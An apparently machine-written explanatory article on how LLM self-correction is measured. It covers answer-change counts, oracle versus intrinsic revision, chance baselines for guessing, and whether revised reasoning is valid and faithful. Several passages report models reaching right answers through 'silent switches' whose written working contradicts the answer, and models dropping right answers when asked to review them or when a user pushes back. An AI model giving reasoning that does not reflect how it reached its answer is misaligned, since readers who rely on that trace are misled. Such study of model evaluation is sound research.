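# Lucky Guesses and Real Self-Correction: Checking the Reasoning Behind a Model's Corrected Answers

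## How self-correction is measured from final answers

In self-correction, a large language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a prompt) reviews its own answer and then writes a second one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, trace the idea to the hypothesis that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. Researchers have tried self-correction on arithmetic, programming, question answering and many other tasks, with results ranging from large gains to clear losses.

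Most of these results count a correction whenever the first answer is wrong and the second is right. The model may have found its mistake and repaired the argument, but it may also have guessed, started over without addressing the mistake, or reached the right answer through an argument that is still faulty. Published rates don't distinguish between these cases.

### The test

In a typical test, the model answers a question, is prompted to review its answer and write down any problems, and is then prompted to answer the original question again with that critique in view. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this sequence in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and one of their review prompts instructed the model to assume that its answer might be either right or wrong. Some experimenters skip the critique and ask only for a revised answer, a method Kamoi and colleagues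 call direct refinement.

A program then extracts the final answer from each of the two responses and compares it with an answer key. The answer is a number on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions, and a letter on a multiple-choice test. The program does not score the written reasoning that leads to the answer (the trace, or chain of thought).

### Four outcomes and three rates

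Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times (RR), right then wrong (RW), wrong then right (WR), or wrong both times (WW). With N questions in all, three quantities follow:

- raw correction rate = WR / (WR + WW), the share of wrong first answers that became right
- right-to-wrong rate = RW / (RR + RW), the share of right first answers that became wrong
- net gain = (WR − RW) / N, which equals accuracy after revision minus accuracy before it

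In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) ran 29 openly available models through one round of revision and published the counts for six pairings of model and test. The table shows the counts for four of these pairings. BoolQ is a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage of text.

| Model and test | RR | RW | WR | WW | Raw correction rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Net gain (points) |
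|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, yet one lost 1.1 points of accuracy and the other gained 25.5. OLMo repaired a much smaller share than the larger Llama did on the same test and still came out ahead. The sizes of the two pools explain this. Llama-3.1-70B started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, so spoiling 5.4% of the right answers cost more than repairing 35.0% of the wrong ones brought in. With *a* for the accuracy of the first answers, the relation is

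net gain = (1 − *a*) × raw correction rate − *a* × right-to-wrong rate

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when the raw correction rate is more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times the right-to-wrong rate. For a model that gets 90% of its first answers right, that factor is nine.

Net gain alone doesn't show how many errors a model repairs, because a gain near zero can come from repairing and spoiling very few answers or a great many. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three models whose accuracy on BoolQ barely changed after self-correction: Deepseek-7B-Chat went from 57.8% to 57.6%, Deepseek-67B-Chat stayed at 69.8%, and Llama3-70B-Instruct went from 76.3% to 76.4%. Their raw correction rates were 1.2%, 23.4% and 49.3%. Per thousand questions, Deepseek-7B-Chat repaired about 5 wrong answers and turned about 7 right answers wrong, while Llama3-70B-Instruct repaired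 about 117 and spoiled about as many.

The wording of the request also affects the raw correction rate. When Yang and colleagues replaced a plain repeat of the question with a prompt that urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to find errors, its average correction rate over three tests rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. Reporting only the correction rate makes the model look better at correction, when it may just be changing more answers.

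Strong models make few errors, so their correction rates are hard to estimate precisely. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 30 wrong and corrected 5 of them (16.7%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%, interval 20% to 34%). Li concludes that weaker models correct more of their errors, but the intervals overlap so much that this comparison supports the conclusion only weakly. Li also sent only the wrong solutions back for revision, so the experiment can't measure how often models change right answers to wrong ones or the net gain in accuracy.

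### Errors that were never errors of reasoning

Grading programs normally mark a response wrong if they cannot read a final answer from it. This can happen when a model reaches its length limit before giving the answer, or copies a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. If the first response is unreadable and the second is readable and correct, the question counts as a wrong-to-right change, even though the model may have had the right answer all along.

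Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split net gain into a content part, from questions where the grader could read both answers, and a format part, from questions where it could read only one. The format part was usually larger in the 12 pairings of model and test that had an appreciable share of unreadable first answers. They then took reasoning the models had already written and forced each model to end it with a readable answer. This removed a median 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the content part. In a smaller, exploratory check on two much larger models, the content part was exactly zero in all five pairings, while the apparent gain was as high as 27.5 points.

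Problems other than parsing can also lower the accuracy of a model's first answers. In the table above, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K from a starting accuracy of just 17.4%. Yang and colleagues recorded 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same test, so something in Zhang's set-up probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers, and part of the gain may be recovery from that. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair when the first answer is not the best the model could have given with the same information.

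Self-Refine, which introduced an early revision method, reported that revision raised the score on a constrained-writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions about the task than the opening prompt did. When they moved those instructions into the opening prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

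### Intrinsic revision and oracle feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, the model receives no outside information about whether its first answer was right. With oracle feedback, the experimenter uses the answer key during the test. In the version that Huang and colleagues examined, wrong answers get further attempts, but revision stops as soon as an answer matches the key. A right answer therefore cannot become wrong, so the second term of the net-gain formula is zero and revision cannot lower accuracy.

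Using the answer key to decide when to stop revising made a large difference for the models of 2023. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 75.1% after one round of revision without it and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% after one round without it. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrong options that look relevant to the question, which lead the model to abandon the right answer when it is asked to review its work. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it. Earlier papers had reported oracle results, meaning those obtained with the key, as evidence of self-correction, but Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right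 answers has little reason to ask the model.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, repeated the comparison on newer models with four-choice mathematics questions. In the oracle condition, they told the model only whether each first answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o scored 80.1% at first, 79.1% after intrinsic revision and 86.5% with the oracle. With the oracle, it corrected only a third of its errors, about the rate expected from guessing at random among the three remaining options. Mistral-Large corrected just 17.1% of its errors, but its accuracy still rose from 75.0% to 77.6% because it kept nearly all the answers it was told were right. Much of the benefit of an oracle, especially for weaker models, comes from preventing them from changing right answers.

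Outside feedback can include much more than whether an answer is right or wrong. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored 34 models on 1,000 problems, using a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria for each problem instead of a single answer key. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points. When the experimenters told the models which criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. A model given this list doesn't have to find its own mistakes, so the guided score mainly measures how well it makes requested changes.

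### Gains that depend on the task

The 2023 results do not hold for every later model and task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested intrinsic revision with five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model whose version varied by test. The six benchmarks were Boolean satisfiability, the reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. They asked for a separate critique on the reasoning puzzles and exam questions, and for a direct revision on the other four benchmarks.

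The largest gains came on satisfiability, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all questions. However, the revision prompt spelled out a clause-by-clause check that the opening prompt lacked, so fuller instructions may account for some of the improvement.

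Results were less even elsewhere. Pooled over the five models, revised answers scored higher than first answers on every benchmark, but two of the five models scored lower after revision on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right on 12.75% of all questions there and right answers to wrong on 13.25%. In Codenames it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Across the 23 kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average gain tended to be larger where two other language models rated answers easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Results were also mixed in Zhang's wider panel, where revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

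Low starting accuracy can make revision look better than it is, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam show. Mistral Large's accuracy on 200 questions rose from 9.5% to 12.5% after revision, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The model corrected 18 of its 181 wrong answers but changed 12 of its 19 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because so few of its answers were right to begin with.

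*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods. It reports both conditional rates, which it calls the "correction rate" and "misjudgment rate", and calculates them from answers alone. On three difficult tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correction rate of 40.8% and a misjudgment rate of 7.5% when it used a method in which the model writes and answers its own verification questions. With a method that consults outside sources, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%.

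On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the self-questioning method corrected 52.1% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right answers wrong. Tie and colleagues take these rates as a sign of effective correction, but the net gain also depends on the starting accuracy. Claude's initial accuracy was 88.3%. If the two rates apply at that accuracy, the net gain is about 0.2 percentage points.

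### What the counts leave out

Counting final answers cannot distinguish a real correction from a lucky change. A model that switched between answers with little idea of which was right could produce about the same counts as Mistral Large did on Humanity's Last Exam.

The tally also doesn't show whether sound reasoning supports the new answer. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong when asked directly, yet it turned 43 of them into right answers when asked to revise. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a wider gap on small sets of failed mathematics problems. Two models of roughly 70 billion parameters reached the right final answer in 70 to 77% of trials, but their correction rate was 0 to 17% under a strict count that excluded reworking the problem without mentioning the error. Many of the right answers apparently came from such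 reworking, and a match with the answer key doesn't show whether the new working was valid.

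## What would make a correction real

Suppose a model has to solve this problem: a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, so how far does it go in 4 hours at the same speed? The model divides 150 by 2.5, gets 50 instead of 60, and answers 200 km. The right answer is 240 km. When a user asks the model to check its work, it could arrive at 240 in at least five ways:

- Repair: "The speed was wrong. 150 ÷ 2.5 is 60, not 50, so the distance is 60 × 4 = 240 km."
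- Fresh solution: "Four hours is 1.6 times 2.5 hours, so the distance is 1.6 × 150 = 240 km."
- Guess: "200 km seems low. The answer is 240 km."
- Cancelling errors: "The speed is 50 km/h, and 50 × 4 = 240, so the distance is 240 km."
- Silent switch: "The speed is 150 ÷ 2.5 = 50 km/h. In 4 hours at 60 km/h, the train covers 240 km."

A program that grades final answers counts all five as corrections. The repair clearly is one. The guess is not, because it gives no reason to prefer 240 to 230 or 260. With the cancelling errors, both steps are false, and fixing only the multiplication would bring the answer back to 200. In the silent switch, 60 is the right speed, but nothing in the working produces it, and using the stated speed would also give 200.

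The fresh solution is harder to classify. Its argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the model knew 200 was wrong, or why.

### Conditions for a supported correction

In the repair, the model detects an error, identifies the speed as the faulty step (localization), replaces 50 with 60, and derives 240 from the new speed. The other revisions meet only some of these conditions.

| Revision | Error detected | Error located | Wrong speed gone | 240 follows from the working |
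|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fresh solution | not shown | not shown | yes | yes |
| Guess | vaguely | no | no working given | no |
| Cancelling errors | not shown | no | no | no |
| Silent switch | not shown | not shown | no | no |

The last condition matters even when a model finds and fixes something. It might point out that its first answer lacked a unit, add "km", and change 200 to 240 in the same sentence. Adding the unit would be a repair, but the new number would not follow from it.

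A supported correction is a wrong-to-right change in which the revised trace no longer contains the original error and validly derives the new answer. Repairs and fresh solutions both qualify. The definition doesn't require detection or localization, because a sound solution need not mention the old mistake. Both are essential, however, to a claim that a model can find its own errors.

An admission of error is weak evidence that the model found one. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, uses separate scales for the two. One covers how an agent presents a revision after criticism, from openly admitting a mistake to changing the text without comment. Another covers whether the agent rechecked the disputed point, and includes a category for agents that say they rechecked but don't show it.

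Models can also name a fault and then commit it again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Three of the eight also judged all the items, and each model then had to explain its failures and try again. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of failed second attempts repeated the earlier kind of failure, compared with about 75% expected from how common each kind was. One model, o4-mini, wrongly stated that a well-known riddle was not part of the test, then submitted it again on the second attempt.

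Weatherhead and colleagues judge a revision by whether it avoids the fault the model itself flagged, and make no assumptions about what happens inside the model. This is a useful minimum, but it would not be enough in the train example, where a model could flag the speed, delete it, and guess 240.

### Measuring detection, localization and correction separately

In the January 2026 study of GSM8K problems described earlier, Li tried to measure these abilities separately. Each model first judged whether its wrong solutions were correct. In separate runs, it revised them without help, with a hint about where the error was, or through up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

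| Model | Wrong first answers | Recognized as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint | Corrected over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) | 90 (60.8%) |

Without a hint, the two weaker models corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times DeepSeek-Chat's rate. Recognizing errors did not go together with correcting them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected at least 28 solutions that it had not recognized as wrong, and Li suggests that some models correct errors "accidentally" by solving the problem again. Alternatively, Haiku may have noticed some of these errors only while revising, since it judged and revised the solutions in response to separate prompts.

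Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's score of 81.5% could reflect good judgment or a tendency to call solutions wrong. To tell which, we also need the share of right solutions that the model accepts.

The hints in Li's study came from the models' attempts to name the faulty step, but Li doesn't measure how often they named the right one. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, although DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 errors with them and 5 without. Bad hints may explain why the other two corrected fewer errors with hints than without. Because Li judged correction by the final answer, all five revisions of the train problem would have counted as corrections.

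Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured more directly how well models locate their own errors. They had eight models write their solutions one step at a time. When the answer key showed that a solution was wrong, the model had to name its first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. In the train example, a model that correctly names the division redoes it, while a model that names the multiplication keeps the speed of 50 and will probably reach 200 again.

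To judge whether a model had cut its reasoning early enough to remove the first error, Samanta and colleagues used the consensus of three Claude models, which all chose the same step in 68% of cases. Models reached the right answer 2.7 times as often when the steps they kept were free of errors as when those steps still included the first error. Larger models located errors more accurately. The factor of 2.7 probably overstates the benefit of locating errors well, because errors that are easy to locate may also occur in easier problems. A model could also get an error-free start by always identifying its first step as the error, which would amount to solving the problem from scratch, but the larger models mostly chose the same step as the Claude models or one close to it.

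Samanta and colleagues also tested the models without the answer key. The models flagged 75.7% of wrong solutions and accepted 74.9% of right ones.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li explains the strongest model's low correction rate with an "error depth hypothesis". On this view, strong models make few calculation errors, so most of their mistakes are misreadings and faulty logic, which are harder to repair. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

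The difference between the models is probably real. After one round the confidence intervals overlap, but after three rounds they are far apart, at 8% to 39% for DeepSeek-Chat and 60% to 75% for GPT-3.5. The evidence that depth causes the difference is much weaker. The models classified their own errors, and the labels may cover only a few of them. DeepSeek-Chat's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from 30 errors, though they fit 4, 3 and 2 errors out of nine. Li also doesn't give a correction rate for each type of error, which is needed to test the hypothesis. Claude 3 Haiku fits the hypothesis badly, because only 37% of its errors were calculation errors, yet it corrected about as many as GPT-3.5 did.

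Other models sometimes repair conceptual errors. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, 28.6% of successful corrections fixed formula errors, 25.1% calculation errors, 24.2% conceptual errors and 15.2% reading errors. These figures don't show which type is easiest to repair, because the shares also depend on how many errors of each type the models made.

A simpler explanation is that the two groups of models had different problems left to correct. Suppose no model can solve 20 of the 500 problems, and a second attempt repairs half of all other errors. A strong model with 30 errors would then correct 5 of them, or 17%. A weak model with 168 errors would correct 74, or 44%. Both models repair errors on solvable problems at the same rate, but those problems make up a larger share of the weak model's errors. Depth would help explain the difference only if, on equally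 hard problems, models repaired calculation errors more often than errors of logic.

Some of the remaining "errors" may also be faults in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the share of faulty GSM8K questions at about 5%, and discarded 26 of the 300 they examined, or nearly 9%. At those rates, 500 questions would include roughly 25 to 43 faulty ones, while DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors. But models match the answer key on some faulty questions, and Li's harder selection may have a different share of them. Vendrow and colleagues also found real mistakes among strong models' remaining errors. Still, a model can't correct an answer that was already right, so right answers marked as errors lower the correction rate, most of all for models with few real errors.

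Models may also differ in how readily they change an answer, but Li does not report this. In *MatSciBench*, 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were repetitions of the first answer.

Among newer models, stronger ones don't always correct a smaller share of their errors. The outcome shares that Stav and colleagues published imply that, on satisfiability problems, Mistral Large corrected 50% of its errors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 58%, DeepSeek V3.1 68%, Claude Haiku 4.5 74%, and Gemini Pro all of the few it made. Gemini Pro was the most accurate of the five at the start and Mistral Large the least. But on the open-ended puzzles of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini Pro corrected only about 9% of its errors, the lowest rate of the five. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model's strength.

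### Correct, valid and faithful

A revision can succeed or fail on three separate points: whether the answer is correct, whether the written argument for it is valid, and whether that argument produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. In the silent switch, the line "60 × 4 = 240" is correct arithmetic, but the trace is invalid because that line contradicts the speed on the line before.

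Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. One way to test this is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If someone edited the repaired speed from 60 to 70, a model that relied on that speed should answer 280.

An argument can be valid or faithful without being both. The original answer of 200 may well have come from multiplying the wrong speed by 4, just as the model wrote, which would make the argument faithful but invalid. A valid argument might be unfaithful if the model remembered 240 from a similar problem in its training data and wrote a sound repair to fit. Sometimes readers can't determine either property from the text. If a model writes "50 × 4 = 240", it could have made a lucky slip, or it could have calculated with 60 while writing 50.

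Researchers use "faithful" in different ways, which makes their results easy to misread. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to text that gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. It counts a recovery from an error as faithful if the model points out the error, and as unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning it. Readers can judge this from the text alone, so it does not establish what caused the answer.

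Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, the reasoning must include all the important causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They add that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the silent switch, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the right value, 13, without comment.

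Silent corrections are easy to provoke. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into reasoning traces in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, and the models often gave the right answer with the error still in place. Silent corrections seem to be much rarer in unaltered traces. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found none, except on questions the models had probably seen during training.

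### Is a right answer enough?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that trust in a solution should come from checking the solution rather than from reading the reasoning text before it. They describe experiments with models trained to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, so that a program could check every trace. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. Models trained on traces from the wrong mazes did as well as models trained on the correct traces, and sometimes better. In a separate study, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

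*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also judges self-correction by its results and concludes that revision is useful only if it improves task performance.

This standard is adequate when someone can check the answer. Anyone can test a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem clause by clause, so it doesn't matter whether the model guessed it. Final answers are also enough for a company deciding whether to add a revision step to a product, if its test questions resemble its users' questions. But final answers are not enough to show that a model can find its mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they warn against treating an "aha" in a trace as a sign of insight.

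Others hold that the written argument must also be valid. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a right answer is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model can also reach it through memory or a shortcut. They propose reporting both the average share of valid steps and the share of traces in which every step is valid. In the silent switch, one of the two steps would pass an arithmetic check, so the trace would score one half on the first measure and zero on the second.

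Validity matters most when people reuse a solution's intermediate steps. Someone who uses the silent switch's speed of 50 km/h to plan a 6-hour journey will expect to travel 300 km instead of 360. The maze experiments do not undermine this standard, because a reader can check a written argument without knowing how the model produced it. A count of valid revisions measures how often a model replaces a wrong solution with a sound one, but not how often it finds its error, because a model can also produce a valid revision by solving the problem afresh.

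The strictest standard is that the stated repair must have caused the change. Barez and colleagues defend this standard for anyone who uses a trace to explain a model's behaviour. An engineer who reads the repaired train solution, for example, might decide to prompt the model to recheck every division. If the model changed its answer because 200 seemed low, and added the division afterwards, the new prompt may not help, even though every line of the repair is valid.

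Faithfulness is hard to establish, since it takes experiments on the model as well as a reading of the text. Nwadike and colleagues treat it as something to measure and improve, and do not require it before using traces as evidence. Requiring it would also be too strict for many purposes. A student who wants to learn how to solve the train problem needs valid working, whatever caused the model to write it.

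### Whether a fresh solution counts

The case for counting a fresh solution as a correction is that the user gets a right answer and a sound argument, and the wrong speed is gone. Stav and colleagues suggest that revision can work by checking an answer against explicit constraints, going back over the reasoning, or giving a second opinion. A second opinion can improve an answer without identifying any mistake in it.

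A corrected answer may not be a real correction, because the model might have produced the same solution without seeing its first answer. Samanta and colleagues point out that when a model starts over, any gain may just reflect variation between attempts.

Both arguments are right, but about different claims. A fresh solution should count as a supported correction because it replaces a wrong answer with a sound one, but it should count as evidence that the model found its error only if models that see their first answers do better than models that just try again. A study can report both supported corrections and errors found. For the five revisions of the train problem, it would record five wrong-to-right changes, two supported corrections, and one case where the model visibly found its mistake.

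## How often a wrong answer turns right by guessing

In the train problem, a number picked at random would almost never be 240. On a multiple-choice test, though, guessing among the remaining options succeeds often enough to produce a respectable correction rate. This rate, called the chance baseline, depends on the number of options, whether the model is told that its first answer was wrong, and how often it changes its answer.

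### Guessing with the answer key

In the first version of their 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues compared random guessing with self-correction that used an answer key. The comparison was on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. Their hypothetical guesser starts from the model's first answers. Whenever the key marks an answer wrong, the guesser picks at random among the options not yet tried.

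GPT-3.5 got 75.8% of its first answers right. After a wrong answer, four options remain, and after a wrong guess, three:

- after one guess: 75.8 + 24.2/4 = 81.9%
- after two guesses: 81.9 + 18.1/3 = 87.9%

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with self-correction, so guessing would account for about 12 of the 14 points it gained. GPT-4 started at 82.0%. Guessing would have taken it to 86.5% and then 91.0%, but self-correction took it only to 85.5%.

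The paper's formula has the round number in its denominator, so rounds must be counted from 1 to give denominators of 4 and 3. Counting from 0 would give 5 and 4, as if the guesser could pick the rejected answer again.

GPT-3.5 probably did a little better than chance. On 1,221 questions it repaired about 170 of 295 errors, and the guesser would repair about 148, give or take 9. In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-4 repaired about 7 of 36 errors, where the guesser would repair 18. The guesser always drops a rejected answer, but GPT-4 could repeat it, so its lower count doesn't mean that it reasons worse than a random process. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to keep its first answers when it revises without the answer key.

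Many newer models do no better than guessing when they retry, either. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests 31 models with "answer until correct" scoring, a method from education in which the test-taker keeps trying after each wrong answer. The prompt lists the choices already rejected. On MMLU, a four-option test of college subjects, a right answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth. Random retries after a wrong first answer earn 1/3 on average, so a model with first-try accuracy *a* that guessed on every retry would score *a* + (1 − *a*)/3 on average.

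When *a* is each model's ordinary MMLU accuracy, 14 of the 31 models beat this guesser and the other 17 score below it. GPT-5 scored 0.969, against 0.959 for the guesser. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.884 against 0.916, and the smallest GPT models were generally slow to abandon an answer after being told it was wrong. Small gaps mean little because the retry scores and the ordinary accuracies come from separate runs with different prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower with retries (0.830) than without them (0.867), which would be impossible if its first tries had been the same in both runs.

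### Telling a model only that it was wrong

When a question has only two options, guessing after an error message always succeeds. If "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no", so a model can switch without reasoning about the question.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested how much it helps to tell a model only that its previous answer was incorrect. They used eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main experiment, each model saw its wrong reasoning and the right answer, wrote a hint that was not supposed to reveal that answer, and then tried the question again with the hint. In the retry baseline, the message that its answer was incorrect replaced the hint.

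Hints raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average, and the bare message by 2.45. These averages may cover different combinations of model and test, so their difference only roughly estimates what the hints added. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan attribute part of the retry gain to "incidental answer changes", especially on binary and multiple-choice questions, where the message rules out an option.

The gains from the bare message, averaged by test from their results for each model, fit that explanation:

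| Test | Answer format | Models tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports Understanding | plausible or implausible | 8 | 4.8 |
| AR-LSAT (logic puzzles) | five options | 4 | 3.6 |
| AQuA (algebra) | five options | 5 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | number | 6 | 1.0 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | number | 8 | 0.9 |

The gains behind these averages vary widely between models. On the sports questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 11.0 points and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3 gained 0.6. The AR-LSAT average comes almost entirely from Gemma-2-2B, which gained 13.9 points while the other three models gained less than half a point each.

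A model that always switched its answer after the error message would score 100% on the sports questions. The small gains therefore suggest that most models often repeated the rejected answer, unless they made very few errors at first. A high correction rate here shows only that a model switches its answer after the message.

### Switching without the key

In intrinsic self-correction, a model that guesses will also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose each question has *m* options and *a* is the share of first answers that are right. On review, the model switches with probability *f*, whether or not its first answer was right, and picks at random among the other *m* − 1 options.

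A wrong answer becomes right if the model switches and happens to pick the right option, so the raw correction rate is *f*/(*m* − 1). A right answer becomes wrong whenever the model switches, so the right-to-wrong rate is *f*. Putting both into the formula for net gain gives

net gain = *f* × [(1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1) − *a*]

The bracket is zero when *a* = 1/*m*. Random switching therefore raises accuracy only if the first answers were worse than random guesses, and lowers it if they were better. The table shows the effect for a model that switches on 20% of questions.

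| Options | First accuracy | Raw correction rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 20% | −8.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% | +4.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 5% | 20% | −12.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 20% | +2.5 |

The correction rate is the same at every starting accuracy, so it doesn't show when switching answers does harm. With two options, it reaches 100% if the model reverses every answer.

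Random switching can also account for large losses. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% without the answer key, the same drop that switching answers at random on 54% of the questions would cause. Its actual switches may have been less random if it tended to pick wrong options that looked relevant.

Comparing the two conditional rates can show whether a model is switching answers at random. If it is, the right-to-wrong rate will be *m* − 1 times the raw correction rate, where *m* is the number of answer options, so the two rates will be equal on a yes-or-no test. In Zhang's BoolQ counts, Llama-3.1-70B changed 35.0% of its wrong answers but only 5.4% of its right ones, so it was not switching at random. This doesn't show that it found any errors, because a model that changes its answers mostly on questions it finds hard, where its wrong answers are concentrated, will also change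 a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), which compares open-ended answers with multiple choice, reports that models rarely changed their answers on a multiple-choice test of ambiguous sentences, whether the first answer was right or wrong. A low correction rate on such a test may mean that the model rarely switches, even if it chooses well when it does.

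To separate these, an experimenter can look only at the wrong answers that changed and compare the share that became right with 1/(*m* − 1). This requires splitting the questions the model got wrong both times into those where it repeated its answer and those where it gave a new wrong one. Huang and colleagues make that split in their analysis of answer changes, but the four outcome shares that Stav and colleagues published don't separate the two groups.

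After a user pushes back, a model's second answers can also be about as accurate as chance. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) compares answers before and after a rebuttal on two physics questions. On the question with five options, weak models mostly rose to about one right answer in five, the rate expected from picking at random among all five. Stronger models stayed about level or got worse. Two questions are too few to say how common this is.

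### Subtracting the guesses

A guessing adjustment estimates how many corrections would remain without the lucky ones. Let *c* be the observed correction rate and *g* the chance baseline. Suppose the model works out the right answer for a share *s* of its errors and guesses on the rest, succeeding with probability *g*. Then *c* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*c* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

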